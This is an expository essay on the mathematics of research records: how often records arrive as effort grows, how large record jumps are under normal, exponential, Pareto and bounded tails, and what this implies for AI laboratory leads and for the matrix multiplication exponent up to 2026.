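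The model does better with human lifespans. In *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, Medford and Vaupel (2019) used 1,943 verified cases of people who lived to at least 110 and died between 1899 and 2014. The number of such people grew by about 6.8 percent a year, so the model predicts a new lifespan record in about 6.3 percent of years in the long run. It predicts about eight records for the whole period, and there were ten. Chance could easily explain the difference, though Medford and Vaupel also note that survival at high ages improved, which the model leaves out. World population grew by only 1.3 percent a year over the same period, so the prediction depends on which group is counted. Applying Yang's formula to research involves the same choice, between counting people with the job title and counting attempts that could plausibly have set a record.

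For comparing fields it is simpler to let time run continuously. If cumulative draws N grow at rate g, the field makes gN new draws a year, and each has a 1/N chance of being a record:

$$gN \times \frac{1}{N} = g \text{ records a year}$$

| Cumulative draws each year | Records a year (g) | Share of years with at least one record | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by 4% | 0.04 | 4% | 25 years |
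| Grow by 10% | 0.10 | 9% | 10 years |
| Double | 0.69 | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Grow tenfold | 2.3 | 90% | 5 months |

Doubling gives 0.69 records a year but only a 50 percent chance of any, because some years contain several.

In Kortum's model, g is the yearly rate of new patents for each product. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, reports that American research employment rose sixfold in four decades, or about 4.5 percent a year. If cumulative research grew at that rate, each product would have a new record about every 22 years. The formula also applies to Jones's recipes. Adding one ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so the best recipe has an even chance of using the new ingredient.

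### A single expansion and continuing growth

Now suppose that a field grows once and then stays at its new size. For 20 years it has made 100 attempts a year, and then its funders multiply its budget by ten, so that it makes 1,000 attempts a year from then on. The expected number of records between two dates is the logarithm of the ratio of cumulative draws, which gives:

| Years after the expansion | Records since, with expansion | Records since, without it | Extra records |
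|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The expansion adds at most ln 10, or about 2.3, extra records, however long the field continues. The record rate first jumps from one every 20 years to one every two. But the new attempts soon make up most of the total, and after another 20 years the rate has fallen back to about one record every 22 years.

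The total of 2.3 is an average. Meyer Dwass proved in 1964 that the number of records set as the total number of draws grows from one large number to another approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. A tenfold increase has a 10 percent chance of producing no records and about an 8 percent chance of producing five or more.

Records keep arriving at a steady rate as long as attempts per year grow by a constant percentage. At 10 percent a year, cumulative attempts rise tenfold every 24 years, and each tenfold rise brings another 2.3 records. Records become less frequent once the growth stops. If a field's attempts per year double annually and then level off, the rate falls from 0.69 records a year to 0.41 after one year, 0.16 after five and 0.09 after ten.

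In this model the distribution of ideas never changes, but observers could easily think it had. During a boom, they may take frequent breakthroughs as proof that the subject is unusually rich in ideas, and when breakthroughs later become rare, they may conclude that the ideas have run out.

### When the draws themselves improve

Athletes today train better than their predecessors, and researchers have better tools. After Yang's negative result, Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick added a steady improvement to the model. Draw n is now

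$$X_n = Y_n + cn$$

where the Y_n are independent draws from a fixed distribution and c is the improvement per period. With one draw per period, the chance of a record no longer falls to zero. It settles at a constant level, even though the field isn't growing, provided the distribution has a finite mean.

The condition excludes Pareto tails with alpha of 1 or less. The best of n draws from such a tail grows at least as fast as n, so a steady improvement never catches up with the most extreme early results. When alpha is above 1, the best grows more slowly than n, and an ordinary new draw eventually beats an outstanding old one.

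The limiting chance is usually hard to calculate, but there is a simple formula if each period's result follows a Gumbel distribution with scale b:

$$P(\text{record}) = 1 - e^{-c/b}$$

This equals Yang's (a − 1)/a exactly, with a = e^(c/b), because the best of m Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by b ln m. If results scatter with b = 2 percentage points and improve by 0.2 points a year, there is a new record in 9.5 percent of years, the same as if the number of attempts grew by 10.5 percent a year instead. We therefore can't tell from the dates of the records whether a field's progress came from more people or better tools.

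*Embedding sequences of successive maxima in extremal processes, with applications* (Ballerini and Resnick, 1987) also treats growth and improvement together. In the Gumbel case the two contributions add, and the field sets g + c/b records a year. In Evenson and Kislev's terms, c could stand for basic research. If effort stops growing but the tools keep getting better, the field still sets c/b records a year.

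A steady improvement also makes records depend on one another. Wergen reports that a record makes another record on the next draw more likely if the distribution has a heavy tail, and less likely if its tail is thinner than an exponential's. Nobody has found a simple explanation, but Wergen and his colleagues used the effect to test for heavy tails. They shuffle a set of measurements, add an artificial drift and count how often two records come in a row. The test can work with fewer than 64 measurements, but they must include the attempts that didn't set records.

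### When the draws become more varied

A field's results can also become more varied without improving on average, for instance because researchers take bigger risks. Krug lets the width of the distribution grow as N^w, where N is the total number of attempts. With w = 1/2, the width doubles each time N quadruples. For large N, he finds that the effect on how often records appear depends strongly on the distribution's tail.

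| Distribution | Expected records grow as | Effect of going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, any tail | ln N | Twice as many |
| Widening, Pareto | (1 + w × alpha) ln N | Twice as many |
| Widening, exponential | (w/2)(ln N)² | Four times as many |
| Widening, normal | w (ln N)² | Four times as many |
| Widening, uniform | √N | 32 times as many |

The uniform distribution is the bounded case with nu = 1. For other bounded distributions, the number of records grows as N^(1/(nu + 1)), which is slower when few results fall close to the upper bound. In Krug's simulations, the number of records for the normal distribution still deviated noticeably from its formula after 100,000 draws, so these formulas work poorly for a field with a few hundred attempts.

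The Pareto result follows from Yang's formula. Far out in the tail, making a Pareto distribution c times as wide multiplies the chance of exceeding any level by c^alpha, so one draw from the wider distribution is worth c^alpha draws from the old one. With alpha = 2 and w = 1/2, each new attempt is worth N of the original ones, and the field sets twice as many records as it would with a fixed distribution.

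Widening a distribution raises the chance of a new record more when the tail is thinner. After N draws from an exponential distribution, the record is about ln N widths out, and widening the distribution by 1 percent raises the next draw's chance of beating it by about ln N percent, which is 14 percent after a million draws. The increase is about twice as large for a normal distribution. In a bounded distribution, the old record is just below the upper limit, and widening makes room above it by raising that limit. Bolder research therefore increases the number of records most in fields that had seemed close to exhausted, and least where the tail was already heavy.

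If a field's effort grows by a constant percentage each year, records arrive at a steady rate when the distribution of results stays fixed. They come faster and faster if the distribution is exponential, normal or bounded and also widens over time. In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) compared 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology. They found that technology records tend to speed up and that almost none of the series resemble draws from a fixed distribution. But they included only series with at least ten records, which favoured fields that set records quickly. Under the 1/N law, it takes about 12,000 draws to expect ten records.

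Results can also become less varied, as when researchers stop trying new designs and make ever smaller adjustments to an existing one. Krug shows that if the range of a uniform distribution shrinks as any power of N, the total number of records stays finite. If the distribution has a heavy tail, records can continue despite some shrinkage. With alpha = 2, for example, they continue as long as the spread shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. If it shrinks faster, the field will eventually set its last record, even if the number of researchers grows forever.

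## How large is the next improvement, and how far ahead of the second best is the best?

For a fixed distribution, the number of draws alone determines how often records appear, but how much each record improves on the last depends on the tail. That improvement is also the gap between the best result and the second best, which matters in any race between research teams.

Suppose ten teams try changes to a training method, one after another, and the tenth gets the best result. The previous record, which was the best of the first nine results, is now the second best of the ten. The record jump is therefore the difference between the best and the second best. For N draws, this difference is the *gap*, G_N.

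When draws are independent and come from one distribution, the average jump of a record set on draw N also equals the average gap between the best and second best of any N draws. The order in which the values arrive is unrelated to their sizes, so knowing that the best one came last doesn't change the likely size of the gap. Someone who has the final ranking of many contests but no dates can therefore still estimate how large the record jumps were at that stage.

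### What one more attempt is worth

Write B_N for the expected best of N draws. The gap determines how much the Nth draw adds to it:

$$B_N - B_{N-1} = \frac{E[G_N]}{N}$$

We can prove this by deleting the last of N draws. That draw was the best with probability 1/N, in which case deleting it lowers the best by G_N. Otherwise the best doesn't change. The average loss is therefore the average gap divided by N.

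Bax (2020), in *Heavy Tails Make Happy Buyers*, uses the same deletion argument to study auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that the gap is the winner's profit. The identity also follows from a formula in Tsirelson (2019), in *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate*:

$$E[G_N] = N \int F(x)^{N-1}\,[1 - F(x)]\,dx$$

The integral without the factor N is how much the expected best rises when the number of draws goes from N − 1 to N.

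Exponential draws with mean 1 give the simplest example. The expected best of N draws is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, so the Nth draw raises it by 1/N. The expected gap between the best and the second best is 1 for every N.

Bax also proves that the expected gap divided by N always falls as N grows, provided the draws can differ. In the auction, a new bidder can take the win from an existing bidder or raise the price the winner pays, but can never help the existing bidders. All bidders are alike, so the average profit per bidder must fall. In research, this means each further attempt adds less to the expected best than the one before, however heavy the tail, as long as the mean is finite.

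The value of one more attempt can fall even as the gap between the best and second-best results grows. With a Pareto tail and alpha = 2, the expected gap rises from 28 after a thousand draws to 886 after a million, while the value of one more attempt falls from 0.028 to 0.0009. Evidence of diminishing returns to research effort therefore doesn't show that the big jumps are over.

By Bax's argument, an additional draw raises the average gap between the best and the second best if and only if, with that draw included, this average is more than twice the average gap between the second and the third. The ratio of the two averages is exactly two for an exponential tail, 2 × alpha/(alpha − 1) for a Pareto tail (four when alpha is 2), and one for a uniform distribution, where all the gaps have the same average.

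### The mean excess

The expected gap averages over all the ways in which N draws might have turned out. But people usually know the current record, u, and want to know how far the next record will exceed it. The next record is simply a draw that happens to land above u, so its average jump is

$$m(u) = E[X - u \mid X > u] = \frac{\int_u^\infty [1 - F(x)]\,dx}{1 - F(u)}$$

Statisticians call this the *mean excess* over the level u. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, trace its study back to 1960. In survival analysis it is called mean residual life, because for people who have reached age u it is the average number of years they have left.

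In Evenson and Kislev's model of plant breeding, the expected gain from one trial is the chance that it beats the current yield u, 1 − F(u), times the mean excess, m(u), which is the average amount by which successful trials beat u.

For an exponential tail with 1 − F(x) = e^(−λx), the formula gives

$$m(u) = \frac{e^{-\lambda u}/\lambda}{e^{-\lambda u}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

at every level. However high the record, the next one beats it by the same amount on average.

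For the standard normal distribution, look at the tail a small distance h above a high level u. The factor that controls it is

$$e^{-(u+h)^2/2} = e^{-u^2/2} \times e^{-uh} \times e^{-h^2/2}$$

and when h is small, the last factor is close to 1. The excess then behaves like an exponential draw with rate u, so the mean excess is about 1/u. This is slightly too high at moderate levels. The exact values are 0.28 at u = 3 and 0.19 at u = 5.

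For a Pareto tail with alpha above 1,

$$m(u) = \frac{u^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha - 1)}{u^{-\alpha}} = \frac{u}{\alpha - 1}$$

so the average jump is proportional to the record itself. With alpha = 2 the next record is on average twice the current one, and with alpha = 5 it is a quarter higher. If alpha is 1 or less, the mean excess is infinite. Ghosh and Resnick show that when alpha is below 1, a plot of the average excess in a sample never settles into a fixed shape, however many data points it contains. (For a bounded distribution, the mean excess shrinks to zero as the record nears the bound.)

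The mean excess and the expected gap measure slightly different things, and under a heavy tail their values differ. After a thousand Pareto draws with alpha = 2, the expected best is 56, so the next record, whenever it comes, will add 56 on average. If the very next draw is a record, however, it adds only 28 on average, because the next draw is more likely to beat a low record than a high one, and under a Pareto tail the average excess over a low record is smaller. Under an exponential tail, the two averages are equal.

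### From a thousand draws to a million

Evaluating the mean excess near the typical maximum shows how the expected gap changes with the number of draws. For the standard normal distribution, the typical maximum is about √(2 ln N), so the gap falls as 1/√(2 ln N). For the exponential it stays constant. For the Pareto, the typical maximum is N^(1/alpha), and the gap grows at the same rate. In numbers:

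| Number of draws | Normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 1 | 886 |

In the normal column, a thousand times as many attempts shrink the gap by only about 30 percent. Many people intuitively assume this kind of thin tail in crowded fields, and even then, more researchers make the next improvement smaller only very slowly.

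Tsirelson shows that the expected gap between the best and second best shrinks with every added draw if the distribution's *hazard rate* rises with x, as it does for the normal distribution. The hazard rate is the density at x divided by the chance of exceeding x. For lifespans, this is the risk of dying at age x among those who have survived to that age. If the hazard rate is constant, the distribution is exponential and the expected gap stays the same.

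A growing field can set records by larger and larger margins even if the tail of its results is thinner than any power law. Majumdar and colleagues treat tails that fall as e to the power −x^δ, where δ = 1 is the exponential. For N draws, the maximum's scale, which also sets the scale of the gap between the best and second best, is (1/δ)(ln N)^(1/δ − 1). This grows with N if δ is below 1, stays constant if δ is 1, and shrinks if δ is above 1. With δ = 1/2, it doubles between a thousand and a million draws. The gap for the lognormal distribution, whose tail is also thinner than any power law, more than triples over that range.

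The expected gap can also alternately grow and shrink as N increases. Tsirelson describes a distribution whose hazard rate oscillates slowly, so that its expected gap swings between about 1 and 3 forever. Nobody has suggested that research follows such a distribution, but the example shows that a trend in past jumps can reverse even if the distribution never changes.

### The chance that a record doubles the old best

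Averages hide much of what matters under a Pareto tail, and there is an exact result that does without them. Once a draw has beaten the old best u, the chance that it also exceeds r times u is

$$\frac{(ru)^{-\alpha}}{u^{-\alpha}} = r^{-\alpha}$$

The level u cancels, so a new record at least doubles the old best with probability 2^(−alpha), whether it comes after ten draws or ten billion.

| Alpha | Chance that a record at least doubles the old best | Median improvement |
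|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 7% |

The result holds even when alpha is 1 or less and the average jump is infinite. The last row is relevant to industrial research because Kortum reported econometric estimates of alpha above 10. If alpha is that high, fewer than one record in a thousand would double productivity.

Under other tails, the chance that a new record doubles the old one falls toward zero as the record rises. If the old record is the typical maximum of a thousand draws, the next record has a one in a thousand chance of doubling it under the exponential tail and about a one in three million chance under the normal. Whether a mature field can still produce a doubling therefore depends almost entirely on whether the tail is a power law, and on its exponent. Measurements of research results, discussed later, give direct evidence about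 that exponent.

### Why a thousand competitors may not bring prices down

The same gap appears in the economic theory of competition. Textbooks usually teach that prices fall to cost when enough firms compete. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) examines how quickly this happens when buyers' tastes are partly random.

Their main model has n firms that sell the same good and have the same costs. The value a buyer places on each firm's version includes a random draw, and the buyer picks the firm with the highest value minus price. Firms set prices before they know the draws. A firm's price matters mainly when the firm is competing to be the buyer's favourite, and a favourite can charge a markup of roughly the amount by which the buyer prefers it to the runner-up. For large n, the markup over cost is therefore proportional to the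 expected gap between the best and second-best draws.

When tastes are normally distributed, going from 10 firms to 1,000 cuts the markup to 47 percent of its 10-firm level, and going to a million cuts it to 32 percent. In the Cournot model, a standard alternative in which firms choose quantities, the markup is proportional to 1/n, so with 1,000 firms it would be one hundredth of its 10-firm level. As more firms enter the market, the markup stays constant if tastes follow an exponential distribution and rises if they follow a lognormal or Pareto distribution.

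Gabaix and colleagues obtain the same large-n behaviour for normal tastes in two other models of demand, one in which buyers spend a fixed amount of money and one in which both spending and quantity can vary. As n grows, the percentage change in the markup per 1 percent more firms approaches a limit that depends only on the tail of the distribution. This limit is −1 for uniform draws, 1/alpha for Pareto draws, and zero for normal, exponential and lognormal draws. When the limit is zero, markups can keep changing, but eventually more slowly than any power of n.

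As partial support, Gabaix and colleagues cite a study by Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss of small American markets, in which markups fell quickly up to about three competitors and then levelled off above zero. This fits the gap between the best and second-best normal draws, which falls from 1.13 for two draws to 0.54 for ten. But those markets rarely had more than ten firms, so they are poor evidence about markets with thousands. The model also assumes that all firms are alike before tastes are drawn, and Gabaix and colleagues call their propositions only suggestive for markets where firms differ.

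### One laboratory's lead over its nearest rival

Under strong assumptions, the gap can also describe one AI laboratory's lead. Suppose L laboratories make equal numbers of attempts, all attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, and each laboratory uses only its own best result and learns nothing from the others.

The second-best attempt in the whole field may belong to the leader too, so the lead over the nearest rival is somewhat larger than the gap between the two best attempts. Treating each laboratory's best as a single draw and applying the deletion argument again gives

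$$E[\text{lead}] = L \times \left( B_N - B_{N - N/L} \right)$$

where N is the total number of attempts. In words, the average lead is L times the amount the expected best would fall if one laboratory had never existed.

For an exponential tail with mean 1, the best laboratory's average lead over the second best is L × ln(L/(L − 1)), where L is the number of laboratories. This is 1.39 for two laboratories and 1.12 for five, and the lead of the best of the five is the same whether each makes 200 attempts or 200,000. Under a normal tail, that thousandfold increase in attempts cuts the average lead among five laboratories from 0.32 to 0.22 standard deviations. Under a Pareto tail with alpha = 2, the lead stays at 53 percent of the leader's own result, so in absolute terms it grows 32-fold. If all laboratories increase their research spending equally, their best results move closer together only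 when the tail is thinner than exponential, and then only slightly.

Real leads are hard to compare with these numbers because which laboratory leads, and by how much, can depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for AI models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

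Astra's overall lead of two points over Fable 5.1 was also no larger than a revision to Fable 5.1's score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, two points away from the score previously published for Fable 5.1. By then another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, shared the top spot with Astra. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above what the trend before Astra would have predicted.

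The assumptions fail in ways that mostly shrink the lead. Laboratories read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. They also combine many improvements in one model, and good and bad luck partly cancel in a sum of many draws. However, a laboratory that makes far more attempts than the rest tends to have a larger lead, which reflects its effort as well as its luck.

Index points have no obvious meaning outside the index, so people often express leads in time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models whose trained parameters anyone can download with models that companies keep private. On cybersecurity tasks, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best private models had six to seven months earlier.

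### Records measured in years

If cumulative draws N grow at rate g, a field makes gN new draws a year, and each adds the expected gap divided by N to the expected best. The expected best therefore rises each year by

$$gN \times \frac{E[G_N]}{N} = g \times E[G_N]$$

Dividing the average record jump by this yearly progress gives its size in years:

$$\frac{E[G_N]}{g \times E[G_N]} = \frac{1}{g} \text{ years}$$

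Dividing the average size of a record improvement by the expected progress per year cancels the gap between the best and the second best. An average record therefore equals 1/g years of expected progress, where g is the continuous growth rate of cumulative draws. This holds for every tail for which the expected best exists. The result is about ten years of progress if cumulative draws grow by 10 percent a year, and about 1.4 years if they double every year.

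The best result improves only when a record is set. With g records a year, each one must contribute 1/g years' worth of progress on average, which is also the average wait between records.

The formula does not depend on the number of researchers. A field with fifty attempts a year and one with fifty thousand have equally large records on average, measured in years of progress, if their cumulative attempts grow at the same rate g. Faster growth makes the average record smaller by this measure. The years are counted at the field's pace of progress when the record is broken. Under a Pareto tail that pace increases, so the expected best will take somewhat less than 1/g years to rise by the same amount.

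For a field of constant size, g is one divided by the field's age, so after fifty years of steady effort an average record equals fifty years of progress at the current pace. If such a field expands tenfold, its average record at first equals only a tenth as many years, because the pace has risen tenfold while the expected jump has hardly changed. The number of years then rises again as records become rarer. A single expansion makes progress look smoother for a while, but it stays that way only if the field keeps growing.

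In Jones's recipe model, the number of draws grows at a rising rate, so the average record is worth fewer and fewer years of progress. Suppose the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year. With 40 ingredients, the number of possible recipes grows at a rate of 0.55 a year, and an average record is worth 1.8 years of progress. With 400 ingredients, the rate is 5.5 a year, and an average record is worth about nine weeks. This is the clearest case in which a larger research effort makes progress smoother without drawing on a finite pool.

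The result also refines Christiano's argument that sudden jumps happen in neglected fields. If draws are fresh, neglect alone doesn't make each record worth more years of progress, but a newcomer can multiply attempts far more cheaply in a small field than in a large one. Suppose a field's cumulative attempts have been growing by 10 percent a year, and a new laboratory quickly makes nine times as many attempts as everyone before it. Under an exponential tail, the expected best rises by ln 10, or 2.3 units, which is 23 years of progress at the old pace. Under a Pareto tail with alpha = 2, the rise equals 43 years of progress. No such newcomer is likely in a field that already receives a large share of the world's research spending.

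Measuring in years also removes part of the disagreement about units. When compute-efficiency multipliers have a Pareto tail, the average gain from one record to the next grows if measured in multipliers but not if measured in their logarithms. The average record is worth 1/g years in both units if alpha is above 1. If alpha is 1 or less, the expected multiplier is infinite, so the result holds only for the logarithms.

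The same calculation applies to laboratories' leads. With five equal laboratories and an exponential tail, the average lead of 1.12 units corresponds to 1.12/g years, or 1.6 years if cumulative attempts double annually. Barry's comparison implies a lead of at most six and a half months in cybersecurity, because the leader's nearest rival can't be further behind than Z.ai was. The model gives a lead that short a probability of about 27 percent, so this is only weak evidence against it. A long series of such short leads would be stronger evidence and would suggest that laboratories copy one another or that their results depend less on a single lucky draw than the model assumes.

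### The spread around the average

Two fields with the same g have equally valuable records on average, but depending on the tail, one may progress by many similar steps and the other by small steps and an occasional enormous one. *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (Schehr and Majumdar, 2013) derives the full distribution of the gap for each class of tail. For exponential draws, the gap is exponentially distributed at every N. For the normal distribution and the rest of the Gumbel family, its distribution approaches an exponential as N grows. For a power law, the chance of a very large gap falls with the same exponent alpha as the chance of a very large draw.

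The next table compares the two types for a field whose cumulative draws grow by 10 percent a year, so an average record equals ten years of progress.

| | Exponential tail | Pareto tail, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average record | 10 years | 10 years |
| Median record | 6.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Records worth more than a century | 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 107 |

A typical record is smaller in the heavy-tailed field. Somebody who saw a dozen records there would have at most an 11 percent chance of seeing one worth more than a century of progress, and would probably conclude that the field advances in modest steps. The average size of its records depends on ones that most observers never see. This dependence becomes extreme as alpha falls towards 1. Bax shows that the expected gap between the best and second-best draws then grows without limit, while the expected second-best draw stays finite.

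It is hard to tell from a few records even whether the jumps between them are growing or shrinking, so one jump that is larger than the one before is weak evidence about the tail. For exponential draws, successive jumps are independent and have the same distribution, so each has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the one before. For Pareto draws with alpha = 2, where jumps grow on average, the chance is 61 percent. For uniform draws, where the record approaches a fixed limit, it is still 31 percent.

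*Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records* (2013) studies sequences in which each jump from one record to the next is smaller than the previous jump. The probability of this pattern follows a power law in the number of draws, and the paper calculates the exponent exactly for the uniform distribution. Its theory also agreed well with the waiting times between large earthquakes. For exponential draws, all orders of the jumps are equally likely, so five jumps in a row will come in decreasing order with probability 1/120. Seeing that pattern would be fairly strong evidence against a constant average jump.

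Whether the jumps between records shrink as a field grows therefore depends on how they are measured as well as on the tail of the distribution. In the table below, the normal draws have standard deviation 1, the exponential draws have mean 1 and the Pareto draws start at 1. Where two numbers are given, the first is for a thousand draws and the second is for a million. The relative size is the expected jump as a share of the expected best after the record is set.

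| Tail | Absolute size | In numbers | Relative to the current best | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Falls as 1/√(2 ln N) | 0.29, then 0.20 | 9%, then 4% | 1/g |
| Exponential | Constant | 1, then 1 | 13%, then 7% | 1/g |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | Grows as √N | 28, then 886 | 50%, then 50% | 1/g |

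## Is there a ceiling, and can past records reveal it?

Normal, exponential and Pareto distributions have no upper limit, so the best result can always improve further. But many measures of research do have a limit. A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, and a training method can't save more computation than training would otherwise use.

Let d be the distance between a result and the ceiling, in units that put the worst possible draw at distance 1. In the simplest bounded distributions, which Krug also uses, a draw lands within d of the ceiling with probability d^nu. The typical best of N draws is the level that one draw in N beats, so

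$$N d^{\nu} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad d = N^{-1/\nu}$$

A larger nu means that fewer draws fall near the ceiling, and the best result approaches it more slowly. When nu = 1 the draws are uniform. All N of them miss the ceiling by more than x with probability (1 − x)^N, so the average distance left is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^N dx = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Twice as many draws roughly halve this distance. With nu = 4, halving it takes 2^4 = 16 times as many draws.

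Record jumps shrink along with the distance to the ceiling. If the current best is at distance d, the next record improves on it by more than s with probability ((d − s)/d)^nu. Integrating this probability over s from 0 to d gives an average jump of d/(nu + 1). The next record covers, on average, half of the remaining distance when nu = 1 and a fifth of it when nu = 4. The next table gives the expected distance left after N draws and the expected jump of a record set on draw N.

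| Number of draws | Distance left, nu = 1 | Record jump, nu = 1 | Distance left, nu = 4 | Record jump, nu = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000010 | 0.029 | 0.0072 |

With a ceiling, adding researchers does shrink the improvement that remains. Going from a thousand draws to a million cuts the expected jump by 82 percent when nu = 4, compared with about 30 percent under a normal tail. A ceiling also guarantees that even the luckiest future draw can't add more than the distance left, which no unbounded distribution can guarantee. If cumulative draws grow by 10 percent a year and nu is 4, that distance halves about every 29 years.

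All of this is useful only to someone who knows where the ceiling is.

### Estimating a ceiling from data

Statisticians usually combine the three limit laws for the best of many draws into a single formula, the *generalized extreme value distribution*:

$$G(z) = \exp\left(-(1 + \xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

The *shape parameter* ξ (xi) equals 1/alpha for a Pareto tail and −1/nu for a bounded distribution of the kind above. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel law. If the ξ that best fits the data is negative, the fit implies a ceiling. The same parameter describes how far results exceed a high threshold. If the ceiling is a distance d above the threshold, the average excess is d/(nu + 1), so the ceiling lies nu + 1 average excesses above the threshold.

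Suppose, for illustration, that 100 sprinters have run 100 metres in under 10 seconds, beating that mark by 0.05 seconds on average. Suppose also that the best-fitting ξ is −0.2, so nu is 5. The fastest possible time is then (nu + 1) × 0.05 = 0.3 seconds below the mark, or 9.7 seconds.

The estimate is much less certain than it looks. For k results above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.08 in this example, so the 95 percent range for ξ is about −0.36 to −0.04. If the average excess stays at 0.05 seconds, the implied limit could be anywhere from 9.81 down to 8.8 seconds. The best of the hundred sprinters would typically have run about 9.82. The data are therefore consistent with sprinters being almost at their limit or a full second away from it. The limit also applies only to the conditions in which the athletes ran. If better shoes or training shift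 everyone's times, we can't tell from the old data how far the limit moves.

A fit can also produce a ceiling where none exists. The normal distribution is unbounded, but its tail above 3 standard deviations closely resembles one with ξ = −0.09 and a ceiling near 6.5 standard deviations. The estimated ceiling rises as the search advances, reaching about 10.4 for somebody who collects more data and fits only the draws above 5 standard deviations.

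A fit can also miss a ceiling that exists. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if the chance of landing near the ceiling vanishes faster than any power of the distance to it, the maximum follows the Gumbel law, just as it does for unbounded exponential draws. Suppose a draw lands within d of the ceiling with probability e^(1 − 1/d). The best of N draws then typically falls short of the ceiling by 1/(1 + ln N), which is 0.13 after a thousand draws and 0.07 after a million. A fitted ξ would tend towards zero, so it would not reveal the ceiling.

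### Matrix multiplication, 1969 to 2026

In one well-documented field, matrix multiplication, researchers now know both the records and the true limit. The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeatedly cutting larger matrices into four blocks and applying his method takes about n^2.81 operations, because the base-2 logarithm of 7 is about 2.81.

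The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the running time for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. A lower exponent means faster multiplication for large matrices, so the ceiling on quality is a lower limit on the exponent. An algorithm has to write down n² entries, so the exponent can't be less than 2, and most researchers conjectured that it was exactly 2.

The table lists the main records. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) gives the history of the early ones, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lists the recent small ones.

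| Year | Upper bound on the exponent |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 |
| 1981 | 2.55 |
| 1987 | 2.479 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | 2.3730 |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 |
| 2023 | 2.371866 |
| 2024 | 2.371552 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

Between 1969 and 1990 the bound fell by 0.43. Over the next 36 years it fell by 0.004.

Every record from 1987 to August 2026 came from Strassen's *laser method*. It starts from an identity that computes several matrix products with few multiplications, but these products share variables. The method takes a high power of the identity and sets some variables to zero so that the surviving products no longer overlap. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an identity that worked especially well, and their successors analysed higher and higher powers of it, so the calculations grew quickly.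 Dupont and colleagues lowered the exponent by 0.00016. They optimised about 7 million parameters, compared with 25,000 for the previous record, and used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs with the help of language models.

The upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent seemed to be approaching a limit shortly before it fell much further. The steps between the four records from 2023 to August 2026 were 0.000314, 0.000213 and 0.000162, each on average about 0.72 times the one before. If later steps had kept shrinking at that rate, they would have added up to about 0.0004, and the bound would have settled near 2.3708. Within two months, OpenAI's AI had lowered the bound to 2.25. That improvement was nearly 300 times as large as the total further improvement implied by the extrapolation, and 28 times as large as all the earlier gains since 1990.

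### What the barrier proofs had established

Theorists had better evidence than a trend line. In 2014 Ambainis and colleagues proved that the laser method, as researchers then applied it to powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd identity, could not lower the bound on the exponent to 2.3725, and that a much wider class of variants could not lower it to 2.3078. Proving that the exponent is 2, if it is, would therefore require a different approach.

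The narrower barrier lasted nine years. The 2023 record is below 2.3725 because it used a refined version of the laser method that the first theorem didn't cover. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had described the then-current record as the end of the line for the method. The refinement then produced four more records, which together lowered the exponent by less than 0.002.

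A new idea about the overlaps overcame the wider barrier. Coppersmith and Winograd had noticed that an index that behaves like a row number in some of the overlapping products behaves like a column number in others. Researchers therefore couldn't merge the products into one larger matrix product, and the laser method discarded many of them. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces OpenAI's advance to a lemma that lets researchers merge the products, with an overhead that becomes negligible for high powers.

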